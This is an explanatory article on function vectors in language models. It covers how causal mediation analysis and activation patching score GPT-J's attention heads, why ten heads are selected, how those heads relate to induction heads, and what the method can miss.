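# Function vectors extracted from attention heads by causal mediation analysis

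## Few-shot prompts, attention heads and causal mediation

A function vector is a list of numbers that represents a task, such as "give the opposite of this word", inside a language model. Researchers compute it from the outputs of a few of the model's attention heads while the model processes prompts that demonstrate the task. When they add the vector to the model's internal state on a prompt without demonstrations, the model often performs the task. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method. Its six authors, all at Northeastern University, posted it as a preprint in October 2023, and it appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024.

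### Tasks that only the examples define

A language model takes a text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that presented OpenAI's GPT-3, found that a large model can take on a task from text alone. In their few-shot setting the prompt contains a number of worked examples, typically 10 to 100, followed by one new input, and the model has to supply the output. Its weights do not change. An antonym prompt with three examples could read:

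> hot → cold, tall → short, early → late, good →

A capable model continues with "bad". The last input, here "good", is the query. Todd and colleagues used ten examples per prompt and a different layout, with each input after "Q:" and each output on a new line after "A:", so their prompts end with an unanswered "A:". Their zero-shot prompts keep only the query in this template. Brown and colleagues used "zero-shot" for prompts with a written instruction and no examples, but the function vector experiments omit the instruction too, so nothing in the prompt identifies the task.

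The antonym prompt never mentions opposites, and "good" on its own could just as well lead to "better", to the French "bon", or to "Good" with a capital letter. The examples must therefore be what leads the model to "bad", but they could do so in different ways. The model might compare the query with each example and work out an answer from the resemblances, without forming a representation of the task. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, point out that a transformer (the network design behind GPT-3 and its successors) has access to the examples and the query together, and could in principle compute an arbitrary function of the two. Alternatively, the model might condense the examples into an internal state that means "antonym" whatever the query is, and then apply that state to the query. There is a task representation to extract only if the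 model works in this second way.

Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples in the prompt or recognises one from its training. A compact task representation is compatible with either answer.

### The residual stream and the output of one head

A transformer turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. The running vector at a token position is the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. For the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer, Todd and colleagues write the state after layer $\ell$ as

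$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_{j=1}^{J} a_{\ell j}$$

Here $m_\ell$ is the output of the layer's feed-forward network and $a_{\ell j}$ the output of the $j$-th of its $J$ attention heads. GPT-J, the open model with 6 billion parameters on which they did much of their analysis, has 28 layers of 16 heads each, or 448 heads in all. Applying the equation layer by layer shows that the final state is the original token vector plus the outputs of every feed-forward network and attention head. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the stream a communication channel because it does no processing itself and the layers pass information to each other through it.

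*Formulation*, a set of class notes on transformer notation (Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii, 2024), explains that a feed-forward network works on each token position separately. Attention heads move information between positions, so everything the last token receives from the examples arrives through them. This is why Todd and colleagues searched only attention heads. A head first transforms the vector at every position with a value matrix, then takes a weighted average of the results over the current and earlier positions. The attention weights depend on how well the positions match under the head's learned criteria. Finally, the head multiplies this average by an output matrix and adds the product to the residual stream.

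In the usual textbook description the last step looks different. The layer lays the averages $r_1, \dots, r_J$ of all its heads end to end in one long vector and multiplies that by a single large output matrix $W^O$, which seems to blend the heads together. But a product of this kind splits exactly along the seams:

$$[\,r_1 \; r_2 \; \cdots \; r_J\,]\begin{bmatrix} W^O_1 \\ W^O_2 \\ \vdots \\ W^O_J \end{bmatrix} = r_1W^O_1 + r_2W^O_2 + \cdots + r_JW^O_J$$

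In the smallest GPT-3 model, each layer has 12 heads that produce 64 numbers each, and the residual stream is 768 wide. One can cut the output matrix into twelve blocks of 64 rows, one per head. Each block turns its head's 64 numbers into a vector of 768, and the twelve vectors add up to exactly what the undivided matrix gives. The head output $a_{\ell j}$ is one of these twelve vectors, $r_jW^O_j$. Elhage and colleagues describe heads as "independent and additive" for this reason, though the independence holds only within a layer, because a head in layer 10 takes as input a residual stream that the heads of layers 1 to 9 have already altered.

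Each head's output has the same number of dimensions as the residual stream, so one can average it over prompts, add it to another head's output and put the sum back into the stream. Combining heads from different layers requires a further assumption, which Todd and colleagues defend by noting that the residual stream is a running sum that gives nearby layers a common vector space. They also cite earlier work in which swapping adjacent layers changed a transformer's behaviour little.

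Despite this additivity, the architecture does not guarantee that an added vector will have a predictable effect. The note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that adding a vector at one layer changes the input to all later layers, which respond non-linearly, so their own contributions change too. Only an experiment can show whether adding an "antonym" vector yields antonyms.

After the last layer comes the output layer, which turns the final state $h_L$ at the last position into probabilities. It rescales the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector $u_y$ for each token $y$ in the vocabulary. The product is a score per token, called a logit. Exponentiating the scores and dividing by their sum gives probabilities:

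$$P(y) = \frac{e^{\,h_L \cdot u_y}}{\sum_{w} e^{\,h_L \cdot u_w}}$$

Here $h_L$ has already been rescaled. Todd and colleagues write $D$ for this whole step and $f(p)[y]$ for the probability that the model gives to answer $y$ after prompt $p$. They measure a head's effect by the change in this probability. $D$ accepts any vector of the right length, so researchers can also apply it to a vector from the middle of the network and see which words are most probable.

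### Causal mediation

Researchers often look for information inside a network by training a small classifier on its hidden states. If the classifier can tell antonym prompts from translation prompts, the states differ between the tasks, but the model might not use that difference. Causal mediation analysis tests whether the model uses it by changing an internal value and measuring how the output changes.

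The idea comes from the study of cause and effect in fields such as medicine. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, and the aspirin has its own influence on the disease. Aspirin is then a mediator, an intermediate variable that carries part of the drug's effect. To isolate that part, Pearl imagines withholding the drug from every patient while giving each one the amount of aspirin that he or she would have taken under treatment. The change in recovery is the natural indirect effect:

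$$NIE = E\big[Y_{x^*,\,Z_x}\big] - E\big[Y_{x^*}\big]$$

$Y$ is recovery, $x^*$ means no drug, and $Z_x$ is the aspirin intake that the drug would have caused. This quantity is hard to measure in a clinic, because the only way to observe how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken if treated is to treat them, and then they are no longer untreated.

The difficulty disappears with a neural network, since one can run the same input repeatedly under any intervention. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used this to study gender bias in language models, with neurons and attention heads as the mediators. In one of their examples, the prompt is "The nurse said that", and the model assigns a probability of 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she" as the next word, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raises the ratio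 to about 13.1. To find how much of this change passes through a given neuron, they keep "nurse" in the prompt, set the neuron to the value it takes when the prompt has "man", and compute the ratio again.

For attention heads, they used different sentences and intervened on the attention weights, which determine where a head draws its information from. In the small version of GPT-2, intervening on 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of intervening on all of them. The effect was not similarly concentrated in a randomly initialised network. This was a precedent for looking for a small number of heads responsible for a behaviour, although Todd and colleagues replace a head's output rather than changing its attention weights.

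Causal mediation analysis requires choosing a mediator and a value to substitute for it. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey Todd co-wrote, lists single neurons, attention heads, whole layers and arbitrary directions in the hidden state as possible mediators. The substitute value can come from a different input, be an average over many inputs, or be zero. The function vector method uses head outputs as mediators and replaces them with their averages over prompts for one task.

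### Activation patching

In work on language models, the practical form of mediation analysis is usually called activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal values, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one internal value with the saved one, and lets the rest of the computation proceed normally. If the probability of "Paris" rises and that of "Rome" falls, that value carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Both prompts are English sentences about the location of a landmark, so patching components that respond only to those shared features does not change the probabilities.

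In an earlier application of causal mediation analysis, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) took 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, with an average probability of 27.0% for the right answer. They added random noise to the token vectors of the subject's name, then restored one hidden state at a time from the undisturbed run. Restoring the most effective state at the subject's last token brought the average probability of the right answer to 19.5%.

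Patching a value from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether that value is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. Suppose a later component can produce the answer only if two heads both supply correct information. Restoring either head alone in a corrupted run then has no effect, so the test misses both, whereas corrupting either one in an intact run would reveal its role. If the two heads are interchangeable, restoring either one brings the answer back, but corrupting only one has no effect. Todd and colleagues patch from intact to corrupted, inserting head outputs from proper few-shot prompts into runs on prompts with shuffled answers, so their test can miss heads that matter only in combination.

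### The observation that prompted the method

Before looking at individual heads, Todd and colleagues tested a cruder intervention. They ran GPT-J on a set of antonym prompts and averaged the hidden state at the last token after layer 12 across the prompts. Then they gave the model a zero-shot prompt with a word that had not appeared in those prompts, and added the average to the hidden state at the same layer. GPT-J answered with the correct antonym 24.3% of the time, far more often than it would by guessing from a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Averaging should cancel most of what is specific to any one query, so much of what remains should relate to the task or the format that all the prompts share.

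The layer average is weak as a general tool. Over six tasks, counting only queries that GPT-J gets right with ten examples, it raised zero-shot accuracy from 5.5% to 9.5%. It helped much more on prompts whose example answers had been shuffled, raising accuracy from 39.1% to 79.5%. Those prompts still show the format and the kind of word expected as an answer, while zero-shot prompts do not, which may explain some of the gap. A whole hidden state also contains the output of every component up to that layer, relevant or not. These results led Todd and colleagues to look for a cleaner signal in particular heads.

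Hendel and colleagues independently found much the same thing, and Todd and colleagues note on their project page that the two preprints went online on the same day. Hendel and colleagues worked with whole hidden states, which they called task vectors. Their method replaces the hidden state, whereas the layer average is added to it. They run the model on a few-shot prompt that ends in a dummy query and save the hidden state at the final arrow at some middle layer. They then run the model on only the real query and an arrow, and overwrite the hidden state at the same place with the saved one. The dummy query keeps information about the real query out of the vector. Across 18 tasks and seven models from the LLaMA, GPT-J and Pythia families, this preserved around 80–90% of ordinary few-shot accuracy, while the same models without examples reached only 10–20%.

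Another experiment by Hendel and colleagues helps show whether the model works from a condensed task or from the examples themselves. They gave the model examples of one task and overwrote the hidden state with the vector of another. With examples that asked for the last item of a list and a vector for the first item, the model returned the first item in 78% of cases. With past-tense examples and a vector for the "-ing" form, it produced the "-ing" form in 95%. Later layers could still attend to the examples, but the model mostly did not follow them. This is good evidence for a compact task state, at least for simple tasks with one-token answers, the only kind tested.

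Neither the layer average nor the task vector identifies which components supply the task information, and Hendel and colleagues say they do not explain how the vector forms or how the model uses it. Nearly two years later, *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), which treats function vectors as concurrent work on the same phenomenon, still described the mechanism as "poorly understood". Todd and colleagues addressed the part of the problem that can be studied with patching, testing the attention heads one at a time.

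## Measuring each head's effect on the answer

To find out which heads supply information about the task, Todd and colleagues compare two versions of a few-shot prompt, one with correct examples and one with the example answers scrambled. They record the vector that a head typically adds to the residual stream when the examples are correct. Then they insert that vector while the model processes a scrambled prompt, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises. They repeat this for every head and rank the heads by the size of the increase.

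### From prompts to a ranking

For each task $t$ they collect few-shot prompts and keep those for which the model gives the correct answer the highest probability. When the model gets a prompt wrong, it may not have picked up the task, and its head outputs would only blur the average. The remaining prompts form the set $P_t$. On each prompt $p$ in this set, the $j$-th head of layer $\ell$ adds a vector $a_{\ell j}(p)$ to the residual stream at the last token. The head's task mean is the average of these vectors:

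$$\bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions, and a head outputs (2.0, 0.5), (1.6, −0.7) and (2.4, 0.2) on antonym prompts with the queries "good", "wide" and "early". The mean of these outputs is (2.0, 0.0). Averaging keeps the first number, which is large for every query, and cancels the second, which varies around zero from query to query.

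Next they build the shuffled-label prompts. The example outputs stay in the prompt but change places, so the examples hot → cold, tall → short and early → late could become:

> hot → late, tall → cold, early → short, good →

The correct answer $y$ is still "bad", but the pairs no longer show opposites. The model first processes the shuffled prompt $\tilde p$ undisturbed, which gives a baseline probability $f(\tilde p)[y]$. It then processes the same prompt again while the experimenter overwrites one head's output at the last token with that head's task mean. The causal indirect effect (CIE) is the difference between the two probabilities:

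$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = f\big(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t}\big)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

The sign $:=$ denotes overwriting. Earlier layers and the other heads in the same layer compute what they did in the undisturbed run. Later layers receive an altered residual stream, so the CIE includes both the head's direct contribution to the final state and its indirect effects through those layers.

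In Pearl's terms, the shuffled prompt corresponds to the untreated patient and the head output to the aspirin. Todd and colleagues depart from his definition by using the same average head output for every prompt, whereas Pearl gives each patient the dose that patient would have taken under treatment.

A head's CIE can be negative because the task mean replaces the head's original output. If that output contained useful information about the query, the patch removes it, and the mean may not make up for the loss.

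The average indirect effect (AIE) is the mean CIE over all shuffled prompts and tasks. With $T$ tasks and $n$ shuffled prompts for each, where $\tilde p_{t,i}$ is the $i$-th shuffled prompt for task $t$, it is

$$\mathrm{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \frac{1}{nT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p_{t,i})$$

Here is a small case with two heads, two tasks and two shuffled prompts per task. All the probabilities are invented.

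| Task and query | Correct answer | No patch | Head A patched | Head B patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym, "good" | bad | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Antonym, "wide" | narrow | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| English-French, "dog" | chien | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| English-French, "house" | maison | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.15 |

Head A's CIEs are 0.08 and 0.06 on the antonym prompts, averaging 0.07, and 0.04 and 0.06 on the French prompts, averaging 0.05. Its AIE is the mean of those two averages, 0.06. Head B's CIEs average 0.005 on the antonym prompts and 0.085 on the French prompts, so its AIE is 0.045. Head A ranks higher, although head B has a larger average effect on the French prompts.

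The highest AIE of any head in GPT-J is about 0.053, so patching even that head raises the probability of the correct answer by only about five percentage points on average. Most heads have almost no effect. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), which uses the same score, reports a histogram that peaks at zero and has a long right tail. Todd and colleagues select the heads with the highest scores, ten of them in GPT-J.

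### Why shuffle, and why average

A patching experiment can only detect components that respond to what differs between the two prompts, so the choice of corruption determines what the score measures. Shuffling the labels preserves the question-and-answer layout, the inputs, and the set of possible outputs. A head that responds only to the answers being French words therefore produces much the same output whether or not the labels are shuffled, and patching that output from one prompt into the other changes little. A head scores well only if its output depends on how inputs and outputs are paired.

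The features that shuffling preserves substantially affect a model's performance. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, varied them separately on classification and multiple-choice tasks. When they replaced the labels in the examples with random English words, models that predict the label directly scored 5 to 16 points lower than with random labels from the correct set. Replacing the example inputs with sentences from an unrelated corpus lowered several models' scores by 3 to 16 points. If Todd and colleagues had used zero-shot prompts as the corrupted version, heads that convey only the layout or the kind of answer could also have scored highly.

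The function vector is mainly used on zero-shot prompts, which have no examples to show the model the layout, the kind of answer or the pairing. Heads that convey the layout or the kind of answer may be useful there, but they score low on the shuffled-label test, so they enter the vector only if they also help with the pairing.

Shuffling can also leave weak evidence of the task in the prompt, because some outputs may stay with their own inputs. A random rearrangement of ten different outputs leaves one correct pair on average, and about 63% of rearrangements leave at least one. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026), which adapts the score to abstract patterns of words, discards any corrupted prompt that preserves the original pattern.

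Other settings need a different corruption. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) studies relations between objects in an image, and its corrupted prompts pair the reference object with a random object that does not stand in that relation to it. In *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026) study prompts that state the task in an instruction. These prompts have no labels to shuffle, so they replace the instruction with unrelated tokens that are equally probable. In a translation task, this also removes the target language, so a head can earn a high score just by signalling "Spanish". An AIE from that experiment therefore measures something slightly different from one based on shuffled examples, although the formula is the same.

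*Causal Head Gating* (2025) proposes an alternative way of scoring heads and describes mediation analysis as the more "hypothesis-driven" of the two. The description is fair, because the experimenter has to decide in advance what a task consists of and build the corrupted prompts based on that decision.

Averaging the head outputs also keeps us from mistaking a head that writes the answer for one that represents the task. Suppose the experimenter instead saved a head's output from a single correct prompt ending in "good" and patched it into the shuffled prompt ending in "good". A head that simply writes "bad" into the residual stream would restore the answer, but we would learn nothing about how the model represents the antonym task. An average over many prompts with different queries contains little of any one answer, so if patching it in still makes "bad" more probable, the rest of the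 model must be combining it with the query.

The safeguard is weaker for tasks with few possible answers. In sentiment classification, the answer is always "positive" or "negative", so both words recur throughout the prompts used to compute the mean. If a head writes answers, its mean output could therefore contain traces of both words.

The procedure patches only attention heads, because only they move information between tokens. It patches them only at the last token, so it doesn't measure their effects at earlier tokens. Some heads may be essential there, for instance because they link each example's output to its input at the output's position.

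### Settings and cost for GPT-J

Todd and colleagues assembled more than 40 tasks but used only 18 for the ranking. They left out the extractive tasks, in which the answer already appears in the prompt, such as picking the last item of a list. From the others, which they call abstractive, they kept those on which GPT-J with ten examples beats the majority-label baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most common answer in the dataset. That baseline is 50% for a sentiment dataset with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, and close to zero for antonyms.

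For each task, the task means come from 100 correct ten-shot prompts and the CIEs from 25 shuffled ten-shot prompts. If an answer has several tokens, only the first is used.

The two numbers differ because the two steps have very different costs. One run on a correct prompt yields the outputs of all 448 heads at once, so 1,800 runs are enough for every task mean. A patched run tests a single head. With 25 shuffled prompts for each of 18 tasks, the total is

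$$448 \times 25 \times 18 = 201{,}600$$

patched runs, plus 450 undisturbed ones for the baselines. The number grows with the number of heads. Llama 2 (70B), the largest model in the study, has 80 layers of 64 heads, or 5,120 in all, and the same 450 prompts would take 2.3 million patched runs, each of them far more expensive than a run of GPT-J.

Pham and colleagues timed the procedure on a single high-end graphics card, which processed 4.57 prompts a minute with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 1.63 with an 8-billion-parameter one. At those rates, 450 prompts would take about an hour and forty minutes on the smaller model and more than four and a half hours on the larger. Their prompts contain one instruction and a query, so ten-shot prompts would probably take longer. The procedure is practical for one model but tedious for many, and researchers have since developed gradient-based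 rankings that are hundreds of times faster.

The compute required also explains why the procedure tests heads one at a time. GPT-J has 100,128 pairs of heads. Patching each pair on every prompt would take about 45 million runs, and testing every group of ten would be infeasible.

### What the score can miss

A high AIE means that a head's average output helps restore the answer, but not that the model needs the head. Testing that requires ablating the head on an intact few-shot prompt, by overwriting its output with zeros or an uninformative average, and checking whether the model's accuracy falls. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) computes Todd and colleagues' score over 37 tasks, with 100 prompts for each, and also ablates the heads.

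Ablation can also mislead, because other parts of the network may compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that disabling one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to compensate. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, this compensation restored about 70% of the lost effect, so the disabled layer's effect was still visible but much smaller. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured compensation for individual heads, in one case across a million tokens with Pythia-1B, and found that many heads in the later layers had partial backup. A head with a high AIE may therefore have contributed to the answer before ablation even if removing it does little damage.

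*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) treats this as a general weakness of experiments that change one component at a time, because they miss any cause that another component can replace. Patching into a shuffled-label prompt largely avoids this error. Shuffling removes the task information from all the heads at once, so the experiment will detect a head that can restore it alone. But the score doesn't show whether heads are redundant. If five heads carried the same information, each would score well, and the ranking would list all five as important even though the model needs only one.

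A head that works only in combination with others has an AIE near zero, because patching it alone restores nothing. Pham and colleagues suspect that this is why their gradient-based ranking picks better heads than the AIE, which "evaluates each head in isolation". They did not test this explanation directly.

Because the CIE is a difference in probability, heads can have a larger effect together than their separate CIEs suggest, even if they don't interact. Heads affect the answer's logit roughly additively, but the probability depends on the logit exponentially. For example, if the correct answer has a probability of 1% and each of ten heads would raise its logit by 0.7 relative to all the other tokens, one head alone raises the probability to about 2%, a CIE of 0.01. All ten together raise the logit by 7 and the probability to about 92%, an increase of 91 percentage points, while their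 separate effects add up to only 10. The top score of only 0.053 in GPT-J therefore doesn't imply that ten heads combined would have a small effect.

The same non-linearity makes scores hard to compare between tasks. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a component which adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. For example, adding 2 raises a probability of 0.1% to 0.7%, 30% to 76%, and 95% to just over 99%. Tasks on which the shuffled prompt gives the correct answer a middling probability can therefore dominate the average, while tasks with a very low or very high baseline contribute little, even if the head does the same thing in all of them. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend the difference between the logits of a correct and an incorrect answer as a steadier measure, though it can also rise when a patch only makes the incorrect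 answer less likely.

Baselines are sometimes high because a model can guess the task from shuffled labels. If a prompt pairs countries with each other's capitals, "Paris" is still a natural continuation after "France". Todd and colleagues acknowledge this and cite Min and colleagues, who tested 12 models, including GPT-J and GPT-3, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones lowered most models' performance by no more than 5 percentage points. For tasks like these, shuffling barely corrupts the prompt, so even an important head has little to restore.

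Researchers disagree about how often this happens. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) found that when examples were chosen to resemble the query, random labels lowered performance considerably on almost all the datasets it compared. Most of the function vector tasks are also open-ended, so they have more possible answers than a classification task. GPT-J still answered 39.1% of Todd and colleagues' shuffled-label prompts correctly, but shuffling seems to have lowered accuracy far more here than in the experiments of Min and colleagues.

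Finally, averaging over tasks can rank a head with a moderate effect on many tasks above a head with a large effect on one. Head B in the invented example raised the probability of the French answer by 0.085 and had almost no effect on antonyms. If its effect on 16 other tasks were as small as on antonyms, its AIE over all 18 would be about 0.009, and it would rank far below a head that raises the probability of the right answer by 0.05 on every task. A translation vector built from the top-ranked heads would then lack the head that matters most for translation.

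Pham and colleagues found signs of this in practice. Vectors built from a single set of heads, chosen for all tasks by AIE, could not usefully perform capitalisation or translation. Choosing heads separately for each task by CIE gave accuracy comparable to that of their gradient-based method. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* also selects heads separately for each relation. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) computes the AIE within each task and keeps the heads that score highly across tasks. This excludes heads that score very highly on only one task, but still favours heads that matter for many tasks over specialised ones.

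For GPT-J with few-shot examples, averaging across tasks seems to hide less. Todd and colleagues also plotted the effects for each task and found that mostly the same heads ranked highest. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) independently reran the procedure on all 448 heads of GPT-J for one task at a time and compared each top ten with the published one. For the antonym task, seven of the ten heads matched, including the same top five. Eight matched for the country-capital task and seven for the past-tense task. The two or three heads that differ each time may be specialized for that task and so rank lower in the average, or they may reflect chance differences between prompt samples.

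## Which heads are selected

Nine of the ten heads with the highest AIE in GPT-J are in layers 8 to 15. Adler and colleagues list the ten by layer and head number, both counted from zero, as 8-0, 8-1, 9-2, 9-14, 11-0, 12-10, 13-13, 14-9, 15-5 and 24-6. Layers 8 to 15 contain 128 of the model's 448 heads, so a random draw of ten would include about three from these layers. Todd and colleagues describe the region as "early-middle". It starts a little over a quarter of the way through the 28 layers and ends just past the halfway point.

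This closeness helps the method because summing head outputs assumes that their layers share a vector space. The assumption is plausible between layers 8 and 15 but less so for head 24-6, which is nine layers above the next-deepest head in the set. Only three layers come after it to turn a task representation into an answer, so this head may act on the answer's probability more directly than the others do.

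The location of the heads may also depend on the tasks. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, built function vectors in GPT-J and the newer Qwen3-4B for antonyms and for two tasks on negated sentences. One negation task requires the model to copy the negation word, and the other requires it to mark the part of the sentence that the negation applies to. They report that their key heads come from middle and late layers. The answers in both negation tasks come largely from words already in the prompt. Todd and colleagues left such extractive tasks out of their ranking, so the two sets of heads need not match.

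The heads were chosen without any extractive tasks but were still useful for them. Todd and colleagues used these heads to build vectors for 22 further tasks, most of them extractive, and adding the vectors made GPT-J pick out the right item much more often. Mostly the same heads also come out on top when heads are ranked separately for each task. Together, these results are good evidence that the set is not peculiar to the 18 tasks used to select it.

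### Why ten

The AIE ranks all 448 heads but does not set a cut-off. To choose one, Todd and colleagues built function vectors from different numbers of top-ranked heads, added them to zero-shot prompts and measured accuracy on each of the 18 tasks. On most tasks accuracy began to level off at around ten heads, though on some it kept rising as they included more.

Ten is therefore a compromise between tasks and doesn't mark a boundary in the model. Todd and colleagues also chose it using zero-shot accuracy, which they then use to judge the vectors, so the results could look slightly too good. The effect is probably small, because adding or removing two heads makes little difference where accuracy has levelled off.

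Accuracy can stop rising even if the eleventh head carries some task information. A head's task mean contains whatever the head adds on every prompt for the task, including responses to the question-and-answer layout or to the position at the end of the prompt. Each additional head adds more of this non-task activity, and lower-ranked heads add less information about the task. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* varied the number of heads used in a model that also processes images, and found that vectors from too few heads represented the relation incompletely, while too many heads diluted it with irrelevant activity.

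For larger models, Todd and colleagues scaled the number up roughly in proportion to the number of heads:

| Model | Heads in the model | Heads in the function vector | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 448 | 10 | 2.2% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 1,024 | 20 | 2.0% |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 1,600 | 50 | 3.1% |
| GPT-NeoX | 2,816 | 50 | 1.8% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 5,120 | 100 | 2.0% |

Later researchers have made selecting the top 2% of heads a convention. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, for example, uses this share and cites Todd and colleagues for the choice. The figure comes from the curves for GPT-J, and a different model could need a larger or smaller share.

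### Where the heads attend

A function vector consists of what the heads add at the last token, so the relevant attention weights are those from that token to the rest of the prompt. Todd and colleagues plotted these weights for six tasks, including plurals, past tenses and capital cities. In all six, the ten heads attended most strongly to the outputs of the examples. In the antonym prompt with the query "good", they would attend mainly to "cold", "short" and "late", and less to "hot", "tall", "early" or the query. The evidence is a set of plots rather than a statistic over many prompts.

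The outputs are a sensible place to find information about the task, because each position in a transformer can draw only on itself and earlier positions. In the pair "hot" and "cold", the position of "cold" is the first with access to both words, so it is the first where the residual stream can represent how they are related. A head that attends there from the end of the prompt can pick up that relation.

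A head that attends to the output word "cold" could be picking up only that word, since attention weights do not show what a head takes from a position. The high average indirect effects (AIEs) of the ten selected heads count against this. Heads that only gather output words do poorly on the shuffled-label test, so what these ten take from the output positions must depend, at least in part, on which input goes with which output.

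### Comparison with induction heads

Induction may be a simpler explanation for the attention pattern. An induction head finds an earlier copy of the current token and attends to whatever followed it. The prompts of Todd and colleagues end in "A:", and in each example the output comes directly after an "A:". At the final colon, an induction head would match the earlier colons and attend to the outputs, whatever the task. The pattern on few-shot prompts therefore cannot show whether a head does anything beyond this matching.

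To identify induction heads, Todd and colleagues ran GPT-J on repeated sequences of random tokens. If token B followed token A the first time, an induction head will attend to B when A appears again. The prefix-matching score is the average attention weight that a head places on B, so a score of 1 would mean that all of its attention goes there. The random sequences have no meaning and no question-and-answer layout, so only a head that matches literal tokens should score well.

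Three of the ten heads showed the induction pattern on random tokens. Head 12-10 scored 0.56, head 8-1 scored 0.49 and head 24-6 scored 0.31. Other heads attend to the outputs on few-shot prompts but do not show the induction pattern on random tokens. In other models, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* likewise found little overlap between function vector heads and induction heads, although function vector heads tended to have fairly high induction scores.

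GPT-J also has heads with high prefix-matching scores and low AIEs, as one would expect of heads that only copy, since copying "cold", "short" or "late" does not help the model answer "bad". Heads 8-1, 12-10 and 24-6 therefore probably contribute something besides copied words. They may find the outputs by literal matching and then carry forward whatever the residual stream holds at those positions, including information about the pairing.

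The evidence falls slightly short of showing that these three heads are induction heads. The score measures where a head attends on one kind of sequence, not what it then writes. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), which uses the same score, calls it a proxy and notes that a true induction head "must be verified mechanistically". The score also has no natural threshold, and a score of 0.31 means more than two thirds of the head's attention went elsewhere.

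The remaining heads must find the outputs in some other way. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) offers one proposal. It describes "symbolic induction heads", which continue abstract patterns rather than the literal ones that ordinary induction heads continue. Symbolic induction heads lie in intermediate layers, attend mainly to the last item of each example and affect the model's performance on relational tasks. Function vector heads have the same three properties, so the paper suggests that the output of symbolic induction heads can be regarded as a function vector.

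The proposal would explain why some heads fail the random-token test. A head that attends to "the item that completes an example" would have a target in every line of an antonym prompt and none in a random sequence. But the three shared properties do not establish that the two methods have identified the same heads, because many mid-layer heads that respond to examples could have all three.

### Heads that oppose the correct answer

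Todd and colleagues select only heads that raise the probability of the correct answer on average. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, asked whether the heads that respond to the examples include some that lower it. Wang calls heads that support the correct answer "writers" and heads that suppress it "cancellers". Wang experimented on Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters.

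The tasks are artificial. A prompt contains four examples, each consisting of two numbers from 0 to 7 and a label, A or B. It ends with a new pair of numbers for the model to label. In one of Wang's examples, the label is A if the two numbers add up to more than 7:

> 3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3,

In what Wang calls the hierarchical family, the hidden rule is one of four: the first number exceeds 3, the second number exceeds 3, the sum exceeds 7, or the numbers are equal. In the modular family, the rule is that the sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. Pairing each family with each of three models gives six settings.

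Wang measures the model's preference for the correct label $y_+$ over the wrong label $y_-$ as

$$R = \log P(y_+) - \log P(y_-)$$

This is zero if the two labels are equally probable and positive if the model favours the correct one.

#### Finding writers and cancellers

The search begins with direct logit attribution, which estimates how far a head's output pushes towards one label without passing through any later layer. The head's score is the product of its output $a$ with the difference between the two labels' unembedding vectors:

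$$a \cdot (u_{y_+} - u_{y_-})$$

Wang subtracted the average score obtained with permuted labels, to isolate the part that depends on the labels in the examples, and kept the heads for which this part was statistically significant. Wang also kept the 20 to 27 heads with the largest positive or negative scores before the subtraction, which gave 20 to 30 candidates in each setting. At least two thirds of every shortlist therefore qualified by the size of their scores, which does not require a head to respond to the labels.

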